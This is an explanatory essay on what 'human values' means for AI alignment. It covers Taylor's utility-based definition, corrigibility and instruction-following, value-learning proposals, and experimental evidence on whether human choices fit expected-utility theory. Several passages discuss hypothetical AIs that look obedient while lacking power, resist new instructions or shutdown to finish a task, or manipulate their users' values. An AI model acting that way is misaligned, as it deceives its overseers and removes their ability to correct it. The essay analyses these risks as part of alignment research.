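# Defining human values for AI alignment: utility maximisation, indexical values and evolutionary history

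## What does it mean to align an AI with human values?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose goals match what people want from them. The problem arises mainly for systems that choose their own means to an end, such as an AI that runs a factory or plans research over months, because they make many choices that nobody checks in advance. Researchers often call the target "human values", which can mean what people say is important, what they choose, what they would choose if they knew more, or whatever the mechanisms of their brains steer them towards. A smoker who says that health comes first but lights another cigarette values health more on the first reading and smoking more on the second.

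Jessica Taylor's 2023 essay "A case for AI alignment being difficult" adopts the last of these readings. Taylor is a computer scientist and a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. Her definition relies on a few ideas from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices.

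### Preferences, utilities and a lottery

A person prefers one outcome to another if she considers it more desirable. If she can compare any two outcomes and her preferences never run in a circle, she can rank the outcomes and give each a number, with higher numbers for the ones she prefers. This assignment of numbers is a utility function. The numbers need not represent money or pleasure, and the preferences need not be selfish. For example, a parent may prefer dying to losing a child.

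A bare ranking is not enough once chance comes in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains why with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and we want to know whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. So we offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and we adjust the odds until she no longer minds which she gets. Say that this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok must then be worth 3/4, because the lottery is worth

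1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

A lottery's expected utility is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility.

The distances between the numbers matter, as well as their order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, someone decides whether to take an umbrella on a walk with a 60% chance of rain. If getting wet is worth 0, carrying an umbrella 5 and walking dry with free hands 10, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home 4. If the three values are instead 2, 4 and 8, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice even though the ranking of the outcomes is the same.

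The zero point and unit size, however, are arbitrary, as with temperature scales. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could just as well have utilities of 1, 4 and 5. So no outcome has an absolute utility, and nothing in the theory makes one person's 10 equal to another's.

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* separates what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means, by assigning utility to outcomes and expected utility to the actions that may bring them about. In his example, a man's sister has pneumonia. Her survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0. She has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it, so giving her the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. The man's desire to give her penicillin is instrumental, so it would disappear if he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia. He would still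 want her to live, because that is a terminal value.

In ordinary speech, people say they "want" both what they value for its own sake (terminal values) and what they value as a means to something else (instrumental values). Yudkowsky thinks the brain distinguishes the two little better than English does. People cannot simply list their terminal values. They have to work back from what they want to why they want it, and they often get it wrong.

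### Taylor's chain of assumptions

Taylor's essay distils, in her own terms, a picture of the problem that she took mainly from Yudkowsky and to a lesser extent from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. She does not vouch for every part of it. She says she aims to find one possible model close enough to Yudkowsky's that the two of them can understand each other, and to see how hard alignment looks under that model. She argues that such a model is useful even if alignment turns out to be easy, because it exposes weak points in the argument that alignment is hard and helps designers avoid the real difficulties. She is writing about highly capable AI that pursues its own goals, and did not count the language models of 2023, or the larger versions then expected, as examples.

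Her account of human values runs in six steps.

1. It must be possible to define human values, at least provisionally. Taylor argues for this one. If people have no values, then they do not value alignment either, and nobody can be seriously trying to achieve it.
2. The human brain contains one or more approximate expected-utility maximisers. This is an assumption, and she labels it as one. "Approximate" is there because an exact maximiser would have to trace every consequence of every option, which is hopeless in a complicated world. A real one has to sample some of the options, or learn from experience which kinds of action tend to turn out well.
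3. There may be a single utility function in the brain or several that compete. She leaves this open and says that the difference does not matter for her purposes.
4. Some of what people want is indexical, which means that it refers to the person who wants it. A hungry woman wants food in her own stomach. Taylor offers this as an observation, and it accounts for some of the selfishness that sets people at odds.
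5. What people want depends significantly on human evolutionary history. Here too she says that she is assuming it. She knows the rival view, on which the brain is mostly a general-purpose learner and human values are what such a learner tends to settle on, and she sets it aside for the time being.
6. An AI that nobody has managed to align would therefore not arrive at human values by itself.

"Human values", then, are what the maximisers in step 2 want. They are not what people say they value, because people misreport their preferences when honesty would lose them approval. Taylor conceded in the discussion after the essay that "wants" might have been the better word.

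Taylor also disagrees with Yudkowsky's choice of boredom as an example of a human value. She thinks it is a poor one, because getting bored helps a person explore and so obtain other things, and she prefers the avoidance of pain. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia feel pain without minding it, so minding pain seems to be separable from feeling it. Her objection to boredom is open to doubt, though. A drive may have spread among our ancestors because it was useful and still be something a person today has for no further reason. Fear of heights keeps people alive, but a child can be afraid without knowing that. What makes a value instrumental in Yudkowsky's sense is its usefulness to the person, not its usefulness to evolution.

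Steps 2 and 5 are assumptions, so evidence against them shows that the situation Taylor describes may not be the real one, not that she reasoned badly. If the brain contains nothing like a utility maximiser, her definition of human values has nothing to refer to. If evolution turns out to matter little, the definition survives, but she loses her reason for expecting an AI to miss the target.

Step 6 also does not follow from step 5 alone. Our ability to do arithmetic depends on our evolutionary history too, yet a pocket calculator, with a different history, gives the same answer to 7 × 8. Taylor needs the stronger claim that a different history would have produced different values. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares defend this claim in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They guess that early humans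 predicted their neighbours by using their own, similar brains as a template, and that sympathy, such as wincing when someone else drops a rock on his toe, was a side effect. An AI that starts without a humanlike brain cannot use this shortcut and has to learn about people from the outside. Yudkowsky and Soares include accidents of culture as well as biology, so their claim is broader than Taylor's.

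### Scoring an AI by its best world

Taylor defines the degree of alignment of an AI's utility function as how desirable, by human values, the possible world it ranks highest is. In symbols, if U is the AI's utility function, V is the human one, and w* is the possible world where U is greatest, the alignment of U is V(w*).

For example, suppose that under human values a flourishing civilisation (A) scores 10, a somewhat poorer one (B) scores 8, and a world with no people left (C) scores 0. As with the holiday scores, these numbers mean that someone with these values would be indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C.

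| | A | B | C | World it ranks highest | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human values | 10 | 8 | 0 | A | – |
| AI-1 | 9 | 10 | 0 | B | 8 |
| AI-2 | 9 | 8 | 10 | C | 0 |
| AI-3 | 10 | 0 | 8 | A | 10 |

AI-1 ranks A and B in the wrong order, but people lose little as a result. AI-2 ranks A above B, as people do, but gets the worst possible score because it ranks C above both. An AI could agree with people on all 499,500 comparisons among a thousand good worlds and still score 0 if it ranked one terrible world above them all. The sizes of the values an AI assigns don't affect its score either. AI-2 would score the same if it valued A, B and C at 2, 1 and 1,000.

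A maximiser powerful enough to bring about any possible world will choose the one it ranks highest, so how it ranks the others doesn't affect the outcome.

The score can mislead for most imaginable AIs, which are not in that position. AI-3 has a perfect 10, but if A is physically impossible or the AI is not clever enough to achieve it, AI-3 chooses C, in which everyone is dead. AI-1 still chooses B. Uncertainty has the same effect. If AI-3 must choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, it takes the coin toss, because it assigns that an expected utility of 9 and B a utility of 0. By human values, B is worth 8 and the coin toss 5. Taylor's measure suits an agent with nearly unlimited power and very little doubt about what its actions will do. The further an AI is from that, the more it matters how it ranks the outcomes below its first choice.

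AI-2 also shows why good behaviour proves little about an AI's values. As long as it can bring about only A or B, it always chooses A, so a tester would find that it agrees completely with people. Taylor similarly argues later in her essay that agents with all sorts of long-term aims would be sensible to do the tasks humans set if their survival depended on it, so short-term obedience is weak evidence of those aims.

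Some people who say that alignment is hard have a much lower bar in mind. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". AI-1 easily meets that standard, and the difference between a score of 8 and a score of 10 doesn't matter to it. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the same minimal sense, partly to answer people who ask whose values an AI should be aligned with. It says that a large majority of humanity would agree on not dying, whatever else they disagree about. So a person could accept that we can't build an AI that scores 10 and still think that the catastrophe can be avoided.

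The question of whose values to use is harder for Taylor to set aside, because her definition needs a single human scale and there are billions of humans. If Alice rates the three worlds at 10, 8 and 0 and Bob rates them at 6, 9 and 0, utility theory provides no way to convert his points into hers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses. Taylor's definition works for one person with one utility function, but applying it to humanity requires a rule for combining people's scales, which she does not give. She relies on people being fairly similar, and grants that an AI devoted to one person's utility function would only partly serve everyone else.

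### Why people would prefer an aligned AI

Taylor remarks that it follows "basically tautologically" that people would prefer an AI aligned with human values. She defines human values as what people want, and an aligned AI as one whose most preferred world is good by that standard, so the claim amounts to saying that people want what they want.

Under the formal definition, it is not quite a tautology, because people who expected A to be out of reach would be wise to choose AI-1, which scores 8, over AI-3, which scores 10. It also does not settle what an AI ought to do. A moral philosopher may hold that the right outcome differs from the one people want. Taylor recognises this possibility but takes alignment as her standard without arguing the point in the essay.

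Still, she is right that the preference itself matters little. Her substantive claim is about evolution, from which she infers that intelligent aliens or other animals would be less aligned with us than we are with one another, and that an AI that no one tried to align would be less aligned still. That could be false. If every capable mind ended up wanting what humans want, people would prefer aligned AI just as much as they do now, but they would get it without anyone working on alignment.

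## Can an AI be aligned without a definition of human values?

Taylor calls it incoherent to talk about alignment without at least a preliminary definition of human values. She adds that if humans turned out to have no values, we would have to rethink what problem we are trying to solve.

Her argument that people without values would not value alignment works as long as "value" means the same thing throughout. Someone who wanted nothing would not want a safe AI, but hardly anyone believes that people want nothing. Sceptics deny that a stable, ordered set of values lies behind people's wants, and a person without such a set can still want very badly not to be killed by a machine. So the argument shows that humans want something, but not that they have values in Taylor's sense.

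Taylor also concludes that long-term values count most for alignment, because if people do not care how the distant future goes, then by their own standards it does not matter. A commenter objected that people alive in a thousand years may have strong views about their world even if we have none, and that we should defer to them. Taylor replied that people who do care about the distant future today probably want roughly what their descendants will want, unless biology or technology has greatly changed those descendants.

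We can talk sensibly about human values without first defining them. People talked sensibly about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H₂O, because they could pick it out by pointing at rivers and rain. Pointing can go wrong, though. In the nineteenth century, mineralogists found that the stones people called jade were two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Phlogiston, which eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off, turned out not to exist. "Human values" could refer to one thing, like "water", to more than one, like "jade", or to nothing, like "phlogiston", and we can use the phrase before we know which.

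Taylor's own definition is closer to pointing at human values than it may seem. "What the maximisers in human brains want" identifies where to look for values, but not whether humans want justice or chocolate. If a preliminary definition only has to do that, she is not asking for much. The harder questions are whether human brains contain such maximisers, and whether an AI could be aligned using a different pointer.

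### Is there one thing to point at?

Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk, argues that "human values" is a useful description of people, not a real object. He compares it to a mountain with several summits, which we can count as one, two or three mountains depending on how closely we look. An observer could in principle find the utility function that a programmer wrote into a machine. Because nobody programmed one into humans, several descriptions of a person's goals may fit her behaviour equally well but imply different choices in a new situation.

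Turchin takes the usual idea of alignment to require a set of facts about a person that is finite and stable, predicts her choices and is morally good. He doubts that psychology can supply one. He cites a 1973 experiment in which John Darley and Daniel Batson watched theology students pass a man in distress on their way to give a talk. About 10% of the students in a hurry helped him, compared with 63% of those with time to spare. He also cites the social psychologists Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett, who estimate that a person's traits or past behaviour have a correlation of about 0.3 at best with what she does in a new situation. Turchin concludes that values do not determine behaviour.

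This evidence is weaker than it looks. A student who values both kindness and punctuality will help less often when helping makes him late, just as a shopper with unchanging tastes buys fewer apples when the price goes up. Low correlations between single acts are also compatible with stable dispositions. Even if any two of a person's acts correlate at only 0.2, the average of twenty acts correlates with the average of another twenty at

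(20 × 0.2) / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83.

The experiment does show that we can predict little about what someone will do this afternoon from knowing that he values compassion. We would also need to know how much he values it compared with everything else.

A better argument from Turchin is that someone choosing between tea and coffee may have no preference until asked, and may then form one that depends on how the question is worded. In that case the AI has no existing preference to discover, and its question helps create one. People also want different things when drunk or exhausted, and Turchin sees no obvious reason for an AI to consider only what they want when sober and rested.

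These problems affect some wants much more than others. As a commenter told Turchin, at almost any moment virtually everyone would rather not suffer a random injury or lose a loved one, however we phrase the question. An AI that respected only such wants would meet the minimal standard of leaving people alive. Turchin would be content with an AI that follows established human norms and otherwise does what he tells it.

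### Following instructions instead

Several alignment researchers also think we should aim for obedience first. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what she wants. Suppose an AI buys apples for its user because it thinks she likes them, but she prefers oranges. Christiano counts it as aligned because its motive is right and it is only mistaken about her preference. A good assistant would try to avoid such mistakes, and in deciding whether to ask her, it would weigh how much the choice matters to her against how annoying she would find the question.

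Taylor's measure gives the same result here. If the AI's utility function amounts to "she gets what she wants, whatever that is", then she and the AI rank the same world highest, and the error is in the AI's beliefs. The two definitions differ in whom the AI serves, since Christiano's mentions only the AI's operator.

Christiano accepts that his approach leaves the question of values open. He writes that "what H wants", where H is the human operator, is an even more problematic phrase than "trying", and that making it precise enough to guide an AI is part of the alignment problem. He later explained that he meant some hard-to-define idealisation of H's wants. The advantage of his approach is that an AI with the right motive could help to work out the rest.

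One critic replied that a well-meaning AI could do damage in the meantime by changing its user's values before anyone asked what they were. It might give her power faster than her moral judgement can adapt, invent entertainments she can't resist, or come up with wrong but extremely persuasive arguments.

Christiano agreed that this was a real problem but thought it less urgent. He put the chance of clearly superhuman AI within twenty years at more than one in three, and guessed that badly motivated AI would then reduce the value of the future by about 20%. The expected loss is therefore about 1/3 × 20% / 20 ≈ 0.3% a year. He thought that work on how society's values change might be ten times less cost-effective. To make these guesses about lost value, he needed only a very rough idea of what is valuable.

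Seth Herd (2025), in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, makes a more practical case. He expects developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason and learn about any topic, to aim for obedience whether or not it is the best target, because they already train their models to follow instructions and because obedience keeps them in control. He also thinks obedience has benefits, since people could tell such an AI to be honest and to help with alignment research, and could later use it to work out how to build an AI that shares human values. Above all, they could tell it to stop. Alignment researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

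Obedience does not guarantee corrigibility, however. If an AI cares only about its latest instruction, and that instruction is to fetch coffee, it has a reason to prevent anyone from giving it a new one, because a new instruction would stop it from fetching the coffee. Herd suggests ranking the AI's standing orders: first shut down when told to, then stay open to new instructions, and only then carry out the latest one. He admits this feels like a clumsy hack. It also doesn't help if the person in charge is foolish or malicious. Herd counts the spread of powerful AIs controlled by many different people among the biggest problems with his approach.

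Taylor also considers corrigibility and AI that avoids large side effects. She thinks both are hard to specify and put an AI at a competitive disadvantage. For example, a paperclip factory that avoids disturbing its surroundings may lose out to one that extracts whatever resources it can. She suggests that an AI might want to be shut off whenever people it has not manipulated would want that, but this requires a way to tell manipulation from honest persuasion.

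A commenter on Herd's essay argued that instruction-following does not avoid the problem of values. We want an AI that does what we mean, and to know what someone means it has to know what she wants, so following her instructions perfectly would be much the same as having her values. Another commenter doubted that even perfect understanding would yield a single answer. If someone keeps trying and failing to give up smoking, we can regard either the smoking or the attempts to stop as the mistake. If someone asks for coffee, an AI could bring her a cup or reorganise her life so that she sleeps better and no longer needs it.

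Herd accepts that perfect obedience would require a perfect understanding of the person's values, but says that his target allows more room for error because the person can explain what she wants in as much detail as she likes and the AI can ask questions. This is convincing for tasks whose results she can inspect and undo, such as a coffee order she can send back if it is wrong.

The argument that an obedient AI needs no definition of human values is less convincing for an instruction such as "make this country prosperous". The AI would have to make thousands of decisions and could ask about only the important ones, so it would need to know what the person who gave the instruction considers important. A rule against drastic, irreversible actions has the same problem, as Christiano's critic pointed out. Every action permanently changes something, even if only the positions of some air molecules,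 so the AI has to know which changes people care about. An obedient AI therefore doesn't need a finished definition of human values, but it does need a working estimate of them, and the more we leave to it, the better that estimate has to be.

### What researchers use in place of a definition

Developers usually get that estimate from human judgements. In a common method, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. The developers then train the model to write the kind of answers that people pick. Increasingly, another AI picks the better answer instead of a person.

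*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines how the research literature deals with values. The team found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four influential papers on training AI with human feedback, and kept the 94 in which value alignment was a central topic. Two team members read each of these papers and answered 13 questions about it.

They report that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. Nine in ten treated values as measurable, and 91% did not specify whose values they meant.

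The figures for preferences and utility maximisation depend heavily on how the team chose the papers. All four starting papers were about learning from human feedback, which normally means collecting preferences and maximising a score derived from them. Smart and colleagues say the utility maximisation result is unsurprising for this reason. Their survey describes one important line of research, and a search that began from Yudkowsky's writings would have produced quite different results.

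The 79% is also shakier than it looks. Pairs of readers agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value. But two people who each answered "no" to a random 80% of the papers would agree on

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of them by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that corrects for lucky agreement, is 0 when readers do no better than chance and 1 when they always agree. Here it is only 0.22. The readers did better on whether a paper relied on preferences (86% agreement, kappa 0.47) and on whether it used utility maximisation (84%, 0.37). On whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing, they agreed only 51% of the time. The team gives its overall agreement as about 85%, but the fifteen figures it lists average 70%. It is probably true that most of these papers do not define values, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

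A developer who offers no definition still ends up with one in practice, because the training data determine what the AI learns to aim for. Smart and colleagues quote a 2022 OpenAI paper that describes its model as aligned with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the company's labellers and researchers, and not with human values in any broader sense. Another paper in the sample says that we don't need to solve the philosophical problem of human values before we can align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe. The two statements are compatible, because a target that represents a few dozen people badly may still rule out the outcomes that everyone dreads.

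One of Taylor's commenters thought this way of pointing would work for human values in general. Since children learn values from examples, the commenter suggested gathering a large set of human preferences and training a model to predict people's judgements. Taylor asked how anyone would check the model's answers. We can see whether a robot has washed the dishes without breaking any, but on her definition values are states of mind, and people's judgements are only evidence of them. The model would learn what people say about their values, and an AI that acted on that would pursue human approval. She thinks people with aims of their own would have reason not to let such an AI control the future.

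### One donor, five definitions

Whether Taylor's objection matters depends on how much people's judgements differ from their wants. Suppose Dana earns £40,000 a year. She says everyone should give away a tenth of their income, but she gives £200. If she spent a few weeks reading and thinking about it, she would want to give £2,000. An AI that manages her money has to decide how much to donate.

| What we take her values to be | Where the AI has to look | Donation |
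|---|---|---|
| What she says | Her statements | £4,000 |
| What she chooses | Her bank records | £200 |
| What she would endorse after reflection | A forecast of her thinking | £2,000 |
| What her brain has learned to value | Her feelings about giving and keeping | Unclear |
| What the maximisers in her brain want | The mechanisms behind her choices | Unclear |

Dana may praise generosity only because her friends admire it. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and Taylor thinks it is widespread. In her view, most civilisations have made people endorse certain values or face censure, and ours probably still does. A commenter disagreed. He thought many people in the past sincerely held values that Taylor finds terrible, and he expected upbringing to shape both what people want and what they say. Taylor agreed that it might, but expected a smaller effect on wants because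 they are harder to fake.

Evidence could help settle this in particular cases. Pretended values should fade once people can act in secret or no longer fear punishment, while sincere values should last. If Dana gives £200 when her colleagues are watching and nothing when they aren't, she probably wants approval. But a child who has learned to enjoy giving isn't faking anything, so Taylor's point about fakery gives no reason to expect that upbringing doesn't change what people want.

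Dana's bank records can also mislead us. She may give little because she thinks charities waste money, or because she never gets round to filling in the form. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), Kaj Sotala mentions an experiment in which children chose between pointing to a tray with five treats and a tray with two, knowing they would get the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed to the five and so got the two. If we inferred their preferences from their choices, we would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

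Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is based on reflection. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and it would act on the wishes they would then share. "Extrapolated" refers to the forecast and "coherent" to the agreement between people, so only the forecast matters for Dana alone. Nobody has to list the values in advance, because the proposal specifies a procedure for finding them.

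But the procedure may have more than one result. Sotala points out that when someone resolves a moral dilemma, the intuitions she decides against may weaken, so the order in which she considers her dilemmas could affect her conclusions. Dana may settle on £2,000 if she reads about malaria first, but on £500 if she first thinks about her mother's care in old age. Someone also has to decide which changes count as improvements. Taylor expects the extrapolated values to be closer to those of people without trauma, even if we start from people who have some. That is plausible, but it assumes that trauma distorts a person's values, and we would also have to decide whether grief or a religious conversion does.

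Sotala looks for values in the way the brain learns. A year earlier, in *Desiderata for a Model of Human Values* (2015), he had listed eight requirements for a definition. For example, it should be useful to AI engineers and fit what psychologists know. He thought utility functions did badly on three of the eight. They do not represent a person's conflicts with herself, they do not change as she does, and they give no guidance when the world changes. American law once held that landowners owned everything above their land. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress and the Supreme Court had to decide whether landowners could keep aircraft out. A ranking of old preferences would not have settled the question, because the answer depended on why people cared about owning land.

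Sotala's own definition draws on reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns from rewards, which distinguishes the reward an agent gets now from the value of a situation, meaning the reward the agent can expect from there on. If a café serves a meal worth 10 units of reward nine times out of ten, standing at its door has a value of 9 before anyone eats. Sotala suggests that the brain stores such estimates partly as good or bad feelings attached to concepts. He defines human values as concepts that cover situations in which we have received rewards, and that we have come to value for their own sake.

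Some evidence suggests that feelings track expected reward. Feelings about one thing spread to whatever leads to it, much as a learning program passes value back from a reward to the steps before it. Someone afraid of snakes may start to avoid zoos, and then to dread invitations that could lead to a zoo trip. Feelings also change with the body's needs, as expected reward does. Rats normally dislike very salty tastes but come to like them when they are short of salt.

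The definition explains why Dana is torn. If her parents praised her for sharing, and the idea of giving still pleases her when nobody is there to praise her, Sotala would call generosity one of her values. But the thought of losing £2,000 is unpleasant, and he has no formula for weighing the two feelings. He concedes that his account does not fully explain inner conflict or why people act against their higher-order desires (desires about what to desire). In such cases, he suggests that the AI predict how the person would reason her way to a decision, but this again relies on reflection, whose result depends on its order. He also focuses on what people like rather than what they merely crave, a choice he calls a conjecture based on intuition.

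Taylor's definition could produce the strangest result of the five. Suppose the maximisers in Dana's brain pursue savings and admiration. The best world by that standard is one in which she keeps her money and everyone believes she is generous. Taylor prefers these inner goals to people's statements because statements can be fake, but Dana sincerely wishes she cared more about giving. On reflection, she would reject the life that an AI perfectly aligned by Taylor's definition had arranged for her. Taylor could answer that this wish must come from some maximiser in her brain, which the AI would also have to satisfy. That may be right, but it depends on what Dana's brain contains.

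## Is the human brain an approximate expected-utility maximiser?

Whether a person's choices look like those of an expected-utility maximiser is a separate question from whether her brain contains a mechanism that estimates how good outcomes are and steers her towards the better ones. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley behaves as if it were minimising its height, but nothing inside it compares heights. A badly written chess program does compare moves and pick the one it rates best, though a spectator might never guess this from its play. Taylor defines human values as what the maximisers in the brain want, so her definition requires the brain to contain such a mechanism. Most of the theory, and most of the experiments on people, concern choices instead.

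### Four conditions on preferences

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person's preferences between lotteries fit some utility function exactly when those preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms.

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
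- **Independence.** If she prefers X to Y, she still does when we mix the same third prize into both. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok must prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then she prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z. No prize is so good, and no disaster so bad, that tiny probabilities of it outweigh everything else.

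They proved that her preferences meet all four conditions if and only if we can assign utilities to outcomes so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The theorem doesn't describe how she makes decisions, or show that anyone's preferences meet the conditions.

### What it costs to break them

One argument for obeying the axioms is that people who break them can be made to pay for nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because it pays so much more. For a $20 bribe, the dean swaps her contract for the assistant professorship. For another $20 he swaps that for the associate professorship,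 and for a third $20 he gives her back the full professorship, leaving her with her original contract and $60 poorer.

An academic who foresaw these offers would stop after the first swap, so Gustafsson changes their order. The dean now announces that he will offer her the associate post and, if she refuses, the assistant post. If she pays him $20 now, he will make neither offer and she will keep her professorship. She reasons backwards. She would accept the assistant post if he offered it, so refusing the associate post would leave her as an assistant. She prefers the associate post to that, so she would accept it. Her choice now is therefore between the associate post and the professorship minus $20, and she pays, although she could have kept the professorship for free by refusing both offers.

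Gustafsson thinks that arguments of this kind support completeness, transitivity and independence, and that a similar argument supports continuity. Writers on AI safety have often gone further and cited "coherence theorems", according to which any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will throw away things it values. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found that none of them has this conclusion.

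Thornley's main objection concerns completeness. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. She might then swap the egg for the album, and the album for the egg minus a dollar, which would make her a victim of a money pump. She can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down, so after giving up the egg she would refuse the egg minus a dollar. Thornley shows that this policy never makes her act against a preference, provided her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to her either.

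A commenter asked how adopting this policy differs from acquiring a preference for the album over the egg minus a dollar. If she is offered those two things after giving up the egg, she takes only the album. If she hasn't given up the egg, she may take either, so a ranking of the objects alone can't predict both choices.

Even a perfect money-pump argument would prove little about the human brain, so we have to look at what people do. The argument would show that some preferences lose people money when someone is around to exploit them, but evolution would remove those preferences only if exploiters were common and consistency took few resources. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites reasons to doubt both conditions. Maximising expected utility can take a great deal of computation for little benefit, and in one economic model competition between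 traders drives the exploiters out of the market.

### Allais's two choices

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample in the early 1950s. First choose between

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

Then choose between

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

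Many people choose A and D. If they are maximising expected utility, choosing A means that

U(1m) > 0.89 U(1m) + 0.10 U(5m) + 0.01 U(0),

and subtracting 0.89 U(1m) from both sides gives

0.11 U(1m) > 0.10 U(5m) + 0.01 U(0).

Choosing D means that

0.10 U(5m) + 0.90 U(0) > 0.11 U(1m) + 0.89 U(0),

and subtracting 0.89 U(0) from both sides gives

0.10 U(5m) + 0.01 U(0) > 0.11 U(1m).

The two results contradict each other, whatever the utilities are. The choices violate the independence axiom, because the pairs differ only in what happens in the other 89% of cases, which is $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second.

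Allais meant this as an argument about what a reasonable person may choose, but psychologists used it to test what people do choose. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a version with smaller sums, among other questions, to support prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give small probabilities too much weight. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Twelve of the 13 contrasts between questions replicated, although most of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

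They report that expected utility theory could account for about 44% of the choices and prospect theory for 91%. A pair of questions like Allais's has four possible pairs of answers. Two fit both theories, a third fits only prospect theory, and the fourth fits neither. Someone who answered by tossing coins would therefore fit expected utility theory 50% of the time and prospect theory 75% of the time. Compared with these rates, expected utility theory did about 6 percentage points worse than chance, and prospect theory did about 16 points better.

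The Allais pattern depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, collected 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the pattern fragile. It tends to appear when the sums are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one, and some designs reverse it.

Economists also disagree about how much of a related pattern, the common-ratio effect, is noise. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. If we divide both probabilities by four, many switch and prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This switch also violates independence. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) examined 14,909 observations from 39 articles and found that this effect also varies with the experimental design.

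Noise could produce the common-ratio pattern even in a woman whose utilities obey the axioms. In a standard model of noisy choice, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Suppose she takes the certain $3,000 nine times out of ten, odds of 9 to 1. Dividing both options' chances of winning by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so her odds of taking the safer option fall to 9^(1/4) ≈ 1.7 to 1, a probability of about 63%. If she faces both choices many times, she will show the common-ratio pattern in 0.9 × 0.37 ≈ 33% of cases and the opposite pattern in only 0.1 × 0.63 ≈ 6%. An experimenter could easily mistake this asymmetry for a real violation of the axioms.

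In 2024 McGranaghan and colleagues argued that the usual tests have this bias. They asked people to value the lotteries instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic effect. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) replies that the valuation test is biased too. The paper proposes a stricter test based on choices, proves that it is unbiased under common models of noise, and finds that the effect is still very common in existing data. So noise probably explains some of the violations but not all.

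### Do people's choices fit any utility function?

People could still rank their options consistently even if expected utility theory is wrong about risk. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) tested this weaker claim on 1,182 Dutch adults. In each of 25 rounds, participants spent a budget on points in two accounts, and the price of a point in each account changed from round to round. The computer then picked one account at random, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, participants were paid for one round, at €0.25 a point.

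For example, suppose Ella has a budget of 100, and a point costs 1 in X and 2 in Y. She buys 20 points in X and 40 in Y. She could have bought 40 in X and 20 in Y for only 80, so she seems to prefer the bundle she bought. In the next round the prices are swapped, and she buys 40 in X and 20 in Y, although her first bundle would now cost only 80. If more points are better, no utility function fits both choices.

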